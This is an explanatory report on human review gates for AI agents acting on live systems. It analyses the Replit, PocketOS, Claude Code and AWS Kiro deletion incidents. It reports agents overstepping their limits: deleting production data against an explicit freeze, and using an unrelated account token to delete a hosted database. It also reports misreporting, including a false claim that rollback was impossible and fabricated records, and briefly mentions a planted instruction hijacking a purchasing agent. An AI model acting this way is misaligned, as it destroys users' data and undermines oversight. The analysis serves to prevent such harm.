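# Risks of letting AI systems act on critical or sensitive records and infrastructure without human review

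## What a human review gate does and when it is worth having

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as querying a database, editing a customer's account, shutting down a server or sending a payment. A human review gate blocks such an action until a person approves it. Organisations that deploy agents have to decide which actions need a gate. Gates take staff time and delay actions, but without one an error can take effect before anybody knows about it. This problem is older than language models. Ordinary software has sent out debt notices and placed stock-market orders with no person checking each one.

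Suppose a hospital asks an agent to clean up 6,000 pairs of patient accounts that look like duplicates. With the narrowest permission, the agent can only read the accounts and count the pairs. A wider permission lets it propose merges for a clerk to review. The next level lets it change the accounts itself, moving test results and allergies from one to the other, and the widest lets it delete the account that seems redundant. The language model may be the same in all four cases. But if it confuses two women with the same name and birthday, the read-only agent produces an error in a report, while the agent that can delete accounts may erase the record of a penicillin allergy.

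The live registration system is a production system, meaning that real work depends on it, here the work of the wards and the billing office. A mistake in a test copy would harm nobody. The agent reaches the live system with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. Software checks the credential but not the reason for the request, so an agent that finds an administrator's key can do whatever the administrator could. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its effects, or can do so only with great difficulty or expense. Deletion can be irreversible, but a good backup makes a deleted account recoverable. A change to an allergy entry becomes irreversible once a doctor has relied on it to prescribe a drug.

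### Approval before, review after, escalation on a signal

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common ways to involve a person. With approval before the action, the agent stops at each potentially consequential step, such as a merge, and waits for the clerk to accept or refuse it. With review after the action, the agent merges first and the clerk inspects the results. With escalation, the agent works alone until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops to ask.

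Review after the action works if the reviewer can catch a mistake before it does harm. If a clerk finds that two patients' records were wrongly merged the same evening, and the patient's next appointment is a month away, little harm has been done. But a payment or an email has already gone out by the time anyone reviews it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, sets out a range of arrangements. At one end, a person approves every action. In the middle, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, or only at critical ones, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the other end, nobody approves anything, though someone may audit the actions later. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, which is why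 most of the argument is about the middle of this range.

Sending only risky actions to a person for review saves a good deal of staff time, but it works only if the system identifies those actions correctly. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system for browsing, coding and handling files in which a language model judges whether the next action could cause irreversible changes or take complex steps to undo. Doubtful cases require approval by default. The user must consent before the agent submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase, but not before it types an ordinary search query. However, a model that has misread the task may also misread the risk. Under joint guidance from CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies, system designers rather than the agent have to decide which actions need sign-off, according to CyberScoop. *A Two-Dimensional Framework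 for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) outlines a way for designers to do this, with rules that block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones and send the rest to a person, based on how reversible an action is and how much damage a mistake would do.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

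Irreversible actions seem to make up a small share of what AI agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the company's customers. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own Claude model classified the calls, and the company could see only part of its customers' systems. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the figures are a poor guide to hospitals or banks.

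### Gates, least privilege, rollback and audit logs

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions that its task needs. Like a review gate, it can prevent harm, but it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. An agent without permission to delete accounts cannot delete them, even if nobody is watching. A gate is suitable when the task sometimes needs the dangerous permission and a person has to tell the right uses from the wrong ones.

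Rollback returns a system or record to its state before a change, so it can repair harm only inside that system. Restoring an allergy entry in the hospital's records, for example, does not help a patient who has already received penicillin. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agent software, takes a snapshot before any destructive action so that the operator can restore the earlier state. It also recommends human approval for irreversible actions that reach outside the system, because a snapshot cannot recall an email or undo a request to another company's service. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* counts the effects that a restoration leaves unrepaired as a separate kind of damage.

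An audit log is a protected record of who or what took each action, when, on what evidence and with whose approval. It lets people find and explain harm. Rollback often depends on it. A hospital that cannot tell which 40 of 6,000 record merges went wrong may have to restore the whole database and lose a day of legitimate entries. The log also needs protection from the agent. According to TechInformed, guidance from CISA and its partners recommends holding any request to delete logs until a human reviewer approves it.

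Software teams have long used a stricter gate called two-person approval, which requires someone other than the person making a change to approve it. But if an engineer approves a change that their own agent prepared, only one person has looked at it.

### When the reviewer stops reviewing

Suppose the hospital puts a gate on every merge and a careful check takes two minutes. Reviewing the 6,000 pairs then takes 200 hours, nearly all of it spent confirming that the agent was right. A clerk with a long queue and a mostly accurate agent is exposed to both approval fatigue and automation bias. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many requests, most of them harmless. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. IMDA, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes it as over-trust in a system "that has performed reliably in the past".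 Unlike fatigue, automation bias can affect the first request of the day.

Either can end in nominal review, in which the reviewer approves a case without examining it. Nominal review is hard to detect from outside because the records still show a name and a time beside each decision. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

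### The cost test

Whether a gate is worth having depends on a comparison between two versions of the same action. Without a gate, the organisation loses money whenever the action is wrong. With one, it pays for a review every time, still takes the loss when the reviewer misses the error, and sometimes pays because the reviewer stopped an action that was correct. Subtracting the losses that happen either way leaves this condition. A gate pays when

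p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D

where

- p is the chance that the action is wrong;
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action;
- L is the loss from a wrong action that the organisation cannot recover afterwards;
- c is the cost of one review, including the wait;
- f is the chance that the reviewer blocks a correct action;
- D is the cost of such a wrongful block.

The left side is the average loss the gate prevents, and the right side is the cost of running it. In an invented example, one deletion in a thousand is wrong (p = 0.001), a review costs $20, and the reviewer wrongly blocks one correct deletion in a hundred (f = 0.01), at a cost of $100 each time. The right side is then $20 + 0.999 × 0.01 × $100, or about $21.

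| Invented case | d | L | Average loss prevented | Cost of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer | 0.8 | $200,000 | $160 | about $21 |
| Reviewer who approves nearly everything | 0.1 | $200,000 | $20 | about $21 |
| Attentive reviewer, with a working rollback | 0.8 | $2,000 | $1.60 | about $21 |

The same gate on the same action is well worth its cost when the reviewer catches 80% of errors, but makes a small loss when the reviewer catches 10%. With these numbers, the break-even rate is about 10.5%. How often real reviewers catch errors is therefore a central empirical question, and experiments have begun to measure it. The organisation also partly controls this rate. If a flood of trivial requests lowers d from 0.8 to 0.1, reviewing each serious request is worth $140 less, and the budget for reviewing the trivial requests doesn't include that loss.

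In the last row, rollback prevents most of the loss that the gate prevented before, so spending $20 on a review to prevent an average loss of $1.60 is wasteful. This holds only if the rollback works and the harm stays inside the restored system.

A gate's failure to pass the test does not justify letting the agent act alone. In the second row, an unreviewed deletion loses $200 on average (0.001 × $200,000), and the weak gate reduces that only to $180. If the deletion saves a clerk ten minutes, it is more sensible to remove the agent's permission to delete accounts and let it mark them as inactive.

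Simpler versions of the test have been standard in decision theory for decades. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) restates one, the cost-loss model, which it traces to work by Murphy in 1977. Under this model, an answer should go to review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review as a share of the loss the fault would cause. With a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss but not if it costs 40%. That rule assumes the reviewer catches every fault. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for errors that survive review, so review is worthwhile when its cost plus the remaining expected loss is below the expected loss without it. If the reviewer is poor enough or the review expensive enough, review is never worthwhile, however unreliable the machine is. The term for wrongful blocks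 matters because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who faces no limit or cost on false alarms could detect every error by rejecting everything.

None of these works supplies measured values for an agent at a hospital, and it is hard to establish that p is as low as 0.001. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,995 cases without an error. The cases must also be independent, and duplicates that came from one badly designed admission form are not. A pilot that finds no mistakes in 200 accounts is therefore weak evidence that p is that low.

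### Losses and duties outside the formula

The formula has a single L, which treats the loss as falling on whoever pays for the review, but often someone else bears it. If $5,000 of the invented $200,000 loss falls on the hospital and the rest on the patient, an attentive reviewer saves the hospital $4 on average but costs it $21, so the hospital has no financial reason to keep the gate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats this as an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision to delegate. The usual remedies are liability, which makes the organisation pay afterwards, and regulation, which restricts the action beforehand. Liability requires a record that connects the harm to a decision, so a missing audit log also shifts costs onto the injured person.

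The test covers one action at a time, so it doesn't easily account for repeated errors. An agent may apply one mistaken matching rule to all 6,000 pairs in a morning. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a planted instruction on a vendor's page to ignore a rival, then places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. In their model, the expected harm per action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because errors spread through them. When the average harm from an unreviewed action is less than the cost of a review, leaving some actions unreviewed can still be worthwhile, but leaving all of them unreviewed may not be. In one of their illustrations, the average harm is 0.8 of the review cost, and the cheapest policy leaves only about 8% of actions unreviewed. They have not estimated the parameters from any real deployment, so the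 percentage only illustrates how quickly spreading errors reduce the savings. For the hospital, this suggests checking the matching rule once, on a sample, before the agent may apply it to the rest. That costs far less than checking every merge, which would cost $120,000 at $20 each. It also catches the error that would do the most damage, though not the occasional pair that the rule gets wrong.

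Legal duties override any weighing of costs. Darapaneni and colleagues treat them as a fixed constraint, so certain actions must never be done without review. Their example is decisions with legal effect on a person under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation.

Finally, people affected by a decision may claim that a human should answer for it, even when it is correct. The formula assigns no value to this, because a reviewer who agrees with a correct decision has caught no error. A patient who disputes a merged record needs someone who has looked at it, can explain it and has the authority to correct it. Nominal review cannot meet this need, because the approver named to the patient never opened the record.

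## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

In July 2025 an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database of business contacts after its user had told it to change nothing. In April 2026 another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Nobody had asked for either deletion, and neither required a person's approval. Both users believed for a time that much of their data was gone, but they eventually got it back.

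### Replit and the code freeze

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in a chat, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, used it to build an app around a database of contacts. He then declared a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to production systems, according to Fortune.

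On the ninth day of the project, the agent reported that the database appeared empty. PC Gamer's *I destroyed months of your work in seconds* (2025) reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission, and the agent replied that it had. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

Only Lemkin's instruction barred the agent from acting, and it still had access to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable. Nothing on the platform seems to have enforced the freeze. In response to the complaint about the freeze, Masad promised a planning mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risk to their code.

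Lemkin next asked about rollback, and the agent wrongly replied that the deletion was irreversible because its command had dropped the existing tables. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that the database was back by the next day. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Masad described a one-click restore from Replit's backups. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) notes that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. A user who believes that recovery is impossible may start rebuilding by hand or abandon the project.

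The agent also created a 4,000-record database full of fictional people, according to a report from The Register reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Lemkin said that he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this. He regarded the false reports and user data as a cover-up, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). But coding agents also generate placeholder records in ordinary work, so the fictional people are weak evidence of concealment. They were still harmful, because a full-looking database makes it harder to notice that the real one is missing.

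Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and the planning mode. With separate databases, an agent that disregards an instruction during development can damage only the development copy. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, each database now has its own history, and only people with editing rights can restore either one. Lemkin kept using the product after what he called "mega improvements".

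### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Most press reports on the PocketOS deletion rely on an account by the company's founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane writes that the company was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, for a routine task in its staging environment, a test version of the software.

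1. The agent encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that a credential it needed did not work as expected.
2. It looked for another credential and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The request was to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage, and this one held the production database.
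4. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.
5. The backups attached to the volume disappeared with it.

Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

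The published accounts conflict on the date of the deletion. Crane's post places it on a Friday afternoon, and Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* gives 24 April, which was a Friday. A report by ABC News on Good Morning America (2026) implies Saturday, when Crane's customers felt the effects. Friday is better supported, since Crane also says a Railway announcement of 23 April came the day before.

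The accounts also conflict on what the agent was supposed to be doing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes PocketOS using the agent on live infrastructure, whereas Crane describes a staging task. Each is partly right, because the task concerned the staging system but the token gave access to the live one. A machine-written entry in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. No account describes anyone telling the agent to delete a volume, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that nobody did.

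The reports conflict most over whether the data was recovered, mostly because they were written at different times. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Early coverage, such as Techzine's, therefore reported that months of data could not be fully recovered. Crane then announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the data was restored 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. He cannot have been counting from the deletion, because Crane publicly alerted him within ten minutes of it and was still waiting the next day. PocketOS and its customers spent two or three days without their recent records but did not lose them permanently.

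### The token, the delay and the backups

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's explanation for Railway, says the company issues tokens with different levels of access. An account token gives access to everything a customer owns, while a project token gives access to one project and can be limited to a single environment within it. The token in the file was an account token. Crane wrote that nothing had warned him of this and that every Railway token in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but partly concedes the complaint about warnings, because the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

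If the token had covered only staging, Railway would have refused the request and the production database would have survived. But a narrower token might still have been too powerful, because most of the limits on Abdelwahab's list restrict where a token works, not what its holder can do there. A token for managing the live project's domains could apparently have deleted that project's storage too. Least privilege would have required a token that could only change domains.

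When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. It erased the volume immediately if a program sent the same command through Railway's API, the interface that lets one program control another. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any authorised request at once. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would very probably have left enough time to undo the deletion.

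Railway's staff knew that API and dashboard deletions worked differently. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard. Railway then restored PocketOS's data after the same kind of command, so the company could do more in an emergency than it promised its customers.

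The backups failed because wiping a Railway volume also deletes all its backups, which Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists as a known limitation. Such backups can still restore yesterday's version of a table that somebody has corrupted, so Crane went too far in arguing that they protect against nothing that matters. But they are useless when the volume itself is lost. A daily backup held elsewhere, under a different credential, would have limited the loss to about a day's bookings.

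Railway held separate off-site copies, which it calls disaster backups. They made the recovery possible, but customers could not count on them in every case. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another business asked for the same recovery after someone had deleted the contents of a database but left its volume intact. The reply was that the situations were very different, because Railway's safeguard covered deletion of the volume, not commands run inside the database.

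Railway responded to the incident with measures that don't depend on what an agent has understood. It extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to make it clearer what each token allows.

### Why an instruction is not a gate

Both users had relied partly on written rules. Lemkin had ordered a freeze. PocketOS had safety rules in its project configuration, and Cursor supplied further rules to the model. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

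A written instruction becomes part of the text from which a language model generates its next output. It makes some harmful commands less likely, but if the model generates one anyway, the instruction cannot stop the software that carries it out. The request that reached Railway contained a token and a volume identifier but not Cursor's rules, so Railway's system could not check the request against them. A permission check, by contrast, runs on the receiving system and applies the same rule whatever the model has generated.

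A good instruction can reduce the chance that an action is wrong (p in the earlier cost test), but the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action (d) stays at zero because there is no reviewer.

Replit is the clearer example of an agent violating an instruction, because Lemkin's order was explicit and he repeated it. At PocketOS, the rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive *git* commands, which act on the history of a project's code, unless the user asked for them. A request to delete storage at a hosting company is not a git command, so a better rule might have prevented the deletion. But whoever wrote it would have had to foresee this kind of request, whereas a token restricted to domains would have blocked the deletion even if nobody had foreseen it.

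The two failures support the claim that an organisation should not rely on instructions alone to stop an agent from causing an unacceptable loss. They do not show that instructions are useless, because agents may follow them in the great majority of cases, and those cases go unreported.

Enforced limits can also fail. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user of Cursor's Plan Mode told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in how the product enforced the mode. Engineers can find and fix such a bug and test the fix, which is an advantage over relying on a written instruction that a model follows most of the time, but a product may still not enforce a limit that its vendor describes.

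A confirmation step counts as human review only if an agent cannot complete it. Crane wanted such a step for destructive requests, and his examples were typing the volume's name, approval through a separate channel, a text message and an email. Typing the name slows down a careless person, but an agent can enter it as easily as it sends the request. A text message to the account holder is a stronger check if the agent cannot read it.

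Unlike a program with a token, Railway's own agent stages destructive changes until the user reviews them. A dispute from May 2026 shows the benefit of this step and the difficulty of verifying such reports. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) reported that the agent had replaced a database volume that its user never meant to delete. An automated reply from Railway said that the user's screenshots marked both changes as discarded, so they had never taken effect. Neither account has independent confirmation.

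### Whether the customers were to blame

Many developers blamed the customers. On Railway's forum, sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company would change its infrastructure. Someone replied that people would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file, as Crane had. The Stack was similarly sceptical of Lemkin and wondered whether he had accepted a model's output without question and without reading the manual.

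This explanation has some merit. PocketOS stored a powerful credential where the agent could read it, and its best independent backup was three months old. Because of these weaknesses, a disgruntled employee, an intruder or a faulty script could have done similar damage without any AI. But each explanation of the incident accounts for a different part of it.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves unexplained |
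|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour | Why a credential problem on a test system led to a deletion | Why one request could remove the database and its backups |
| PocketOS's permissions and backups | Why the agent could reach live data, and why the first restoration lost three months | Why the API lacked the delay that the dashboard had |
| Railway's design | Why the deletion took effect at once and included the backups | Why an agent with a staging task sent the request |

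Crane had an interest in blaming his suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab's post recommends several Railway products as safer routes for agents, including one through which he claims it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue". Even so, the two men agree on the essential sequence of events. Crane's account omits whether PocketOS had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking. Knowing this would help to divide the blame between the two companies, because if PocketOS had allowed it, somebody had switched off an available approval step, and otherwise Cursor's approval step failed.

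A customer can move a token out of a file today, but only the hosting company can add a delay to its API, and that change protects thousands of customers who have never read the documentation. Some customers will always be negligent, which is a reason for the company to provide safer defaults.

### What an agent's "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. In the earlier case, Replit's agent had said it acted out of panic. Headlines presented both replies as confessions.

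A language model generates such a reply like any other text, by producing words that fit the conversation so far. The conversation already contained the safety rules, the deletion command and an angry user's question, so an apology saying which rules the command broke was a likely continuation. The model may describe its actions correctly because it can draw on the visible record of its earlier steps. That record does not contain the internal computation that led to the command, so a statement about motives is a plausible reconstruction and could be false. Live Science adds that agents can produce sycophantic text to appease a user, which would favour a full admission of guilt whether or not it was accurate.

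The Replit agent's claim that it panicked cannot be checked, but there is a direct reason to doubt it. The agent also told Lemkin that rollback was impossible, which anyone could check and find wrong.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot itself. Railway's records can support the account of the deletion request, the token and the time. Several news reports stated as fact that the agent guessed about staging, but that claim rests on what the agent wrote afterward. The audit log and whatever the agent wrote before it acted are better evidence for investigators, though even that earlier text may not reveal the real cause.

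### Deletion reports from autumn 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. He had told it to copy the files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, which describes the mechanism most fully, the agent was cleaning up a test folder that contained 614 junctions. These look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files, so the deletion went through them and removed the originals. The agent deleted roughly 55,550 files in total, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

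The local history that might have restored the files was also destroyed, a backup failure like the one at PocketOS but on a single computer. Claude Code's undo feature covers changes the agent makes with its editing tools but not files it deletes with system commands, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*.

Human review might not have helped here. The reviewer would probably have seen a command to empty a test folder, which the job required. To refuse it, they would have needed to know about the junctions. The report remains unconfirmed. It comes from one Reddit post, since deleted, and TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes the deletion as alleged.

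The evidence of AI involvement is weaker still for *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show that lost the finished edit of a season. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

TV4's explanation changed over the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. A spokesman first referred to a technical fault. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently, which left open the possibility that an employee had used an AI tool. Later the broadcaster announced that its investigation had attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. TV4 has kept the details of the investigation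 private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The loss of the edit, the failed backup and the survival of the raw footage are confirmed, but no AI agent has been confirmed as responsible, so the loss should not count as an AI incident on present evidence.

These reports cannot show how often agents delete things they should keep. Journalists cover dramatic failures, companies have reasons to keep quiet about others, and nobody reports deletions that went as planned. The incident collections that researchers might count from contain errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, another machine-written entry, records permanent data loss, although the user recovered his data. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times agents had the chance to make such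 a mistake. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible is not a failure rate, because an irreversible action can be what the user wanted.

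## Amazon's December 2025 outage and the missing second approval

Nobody had to approve the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, normally required a second engineer to approve changes to production systems, according to the Financial Times. In December 2025, an AI agent reportedly made such a change without that approval, and part of AWS went down for 13 hours. Amazon disputes much of the newspaper's account but has not publicly denied that the second approval was missing.

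### The newspaper's account and Amazon's reply

The Financial Times reported on the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report in detail. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and connected services that a program runs on. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that AWS had already had at least two outages in which engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervening. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Other employees linked the second one to Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool.

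Amazon replied that the December interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. GeekWire reported that the region is in mainland China. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (an identity with a set of access permissions), and said no customer had inquired about it. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, Amazon specified that the user was an AWS employee.

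Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. AWS never published its internal report on the outage, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The claim about Kiro's plan therefore comes from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the company can check it against a log.

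Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing only where it happened. Neither event was the much larger AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, which began with errors in a database service, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

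### How an agent inherits an engineer's authority

Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved in December had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed anyone else's approval. The two accounts are compatible. The engineer's excess permissions allowed the agent to make the change, and no colleague had a chance to object because a second approval was not required.

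Two-person approval depends on separating the power to propose a change from the power to apply it. A role with direct access to production joins the two again, so its holder can skip the colleague. If the engineer then makes the change by hand, one person has at least chosen the command and typed it. An agent working under the same role can remove that person as well. AWS has not published the sequence of events in December, but in general it would run like this:

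1. The engineer describes a problem and asks the agent to fix it.
2. The agent generates a command and sends it with the engineer's permissions.
3. The access-control system checks whether the role allows the command, and it does.
4. The command takes effect, and the log may show only the engineer's name.

If the engineer doesn't read the command at the second step, nobody has checked it, even though the rule was meant to have two people check every change.

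Amazon's defence is that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, which would keep one person involved. But the *Autopilot* page in Kiro's documentation describes a default mode in which the agent runs commands without asking for approval at each step. The product's security page adds that unrecognised commands still need approval in this mode, while commands on the user's trusted list follow a separate policy. Amazon's statement is therefore roughly right about unfamiliar commands but too broad about "any action". These pages date from 2026, and the product may have worked differently in December 2025. Another page warns users never to turn on blanket trust for all of Kiro's tools in production.

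Amazon has not said whether the engineer approved the deletion when asked or had set Kiro to act without asking. Either way, the engineer's own consent would not have counted as a second approval.

### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon argues that the same issue could occur with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". The company's own history supports this as far as permissions go. On 24 December 2012, with no AI involved, an AWS developer accidentally ran a maintenance process on the production data of Elastic Load Balancing, a service that spreads traffic across customers' servers. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) explains that a few developers had standing access to this data, when the system should have required approval each time.

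The developer did not notice the mistake, and the team spent hours investigating errors before it found that data was missing. Its first restoration attempt took several more hours and failed. AWS declared the service normal just under 24 hours after the deletion. It concluded that requiring approval for each access would have prevented the event, and said it used this protection across all its services.

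So the permission fault was not specific to AI. But the comparison is also awkward for Amazon, because the company had known since 2012 what standing access to production could cause.

The people involved in 2012 and 2017 had sensible plans but made mistakes in carrying them out. In 2012 the developer ran a legitimate process on the wrong data. In 2017 an authorised engineer entered one input to a command incorrectly and removed too many servers from Amazon's storage service, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017). If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro instead chose a bad plan and carried it out correctly.

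An ordinary script cannot fail in this way, because it deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step into it. An engineer could, since deleting and rebuilding is a common way to repair a test environment, and a tired engineer might do it to a live one. Amazon's claim therefore holds for manual action but not for every developer tool.

Amazon claims only that a person could have done the same thing manually, which does not show how often people and agents do it. Amazon has also said that it has not seen "compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register, quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, noted that the company had supplied no data for an independent analysis.

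An engineer may hold excessive permissions for years without doing damage because they use the same few commands every week, but an agent given the same role and an open-ended problem may try commands the engineer never would. If so, the misconfigured role and the agent's behaviour are compatible explanations for the outage, since each makes the other more dangerous.

### What a second engineer would have seen

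After the December outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access and staff training. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the explanation of user error, since the safeguards came only afterwards. This objection is weak because peer review exists largely to catch human errors, and AWS also tightened its approvals after the 2012 error, which was plainly human.

It is harder to tell whether the new rule would have stopped the outage, because Amazon has not said what the second engineer reviews. There are at least three possibilities.

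| What the second engineer approves | What they can examine | Likely effect in a case like December's |
|---|---|---|
| The role, when someone creates or changes it | A list of permissions | Could catch the excess permissions, if the reviewer knows what the job requires |
| Each period of access to production | The engineer's reason for needing access | Would probably allow a genuine repair, before the agent has settled on a deletion |
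| Each change | The deletion itself | Could stop the deletion, if the reviewer realises that the environment is live |

"Peer review for production access", read literally, is the middle row. That would have been enough in 2012, because the developer never meant to touch production and would have had no reason to request access. In December 2025 the engineers reportedly had a real issue to resolve, so a colleague would have had good reason to approve their access. But an agent can make the important decision after access is approved. Reviewing access still has some value, since the colleague may ask whether an agent will do the work and with which permissions. But a second person would check the deletion only if the change itself had to be reviewed.

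That review also works less well if the author has not read the change, because reviewers tend to assume that the author understands it and can answer questions about it. A SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, found that only 48% always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it (adding it to a project's recorded history). SonarSource sells code-checking software and benefits from such findings, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

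Some protections don't depend on a reviewer. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all. After the 2017 outage, AWS changed the tool that had removed the servers so that it removes them more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity, according to ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* (2017). A colleague checking that command might well have missed one wrong input in a familiar procedure. The limit applies to both people and AI agents, and a similar one could block the deletion of any environment that customers are using.

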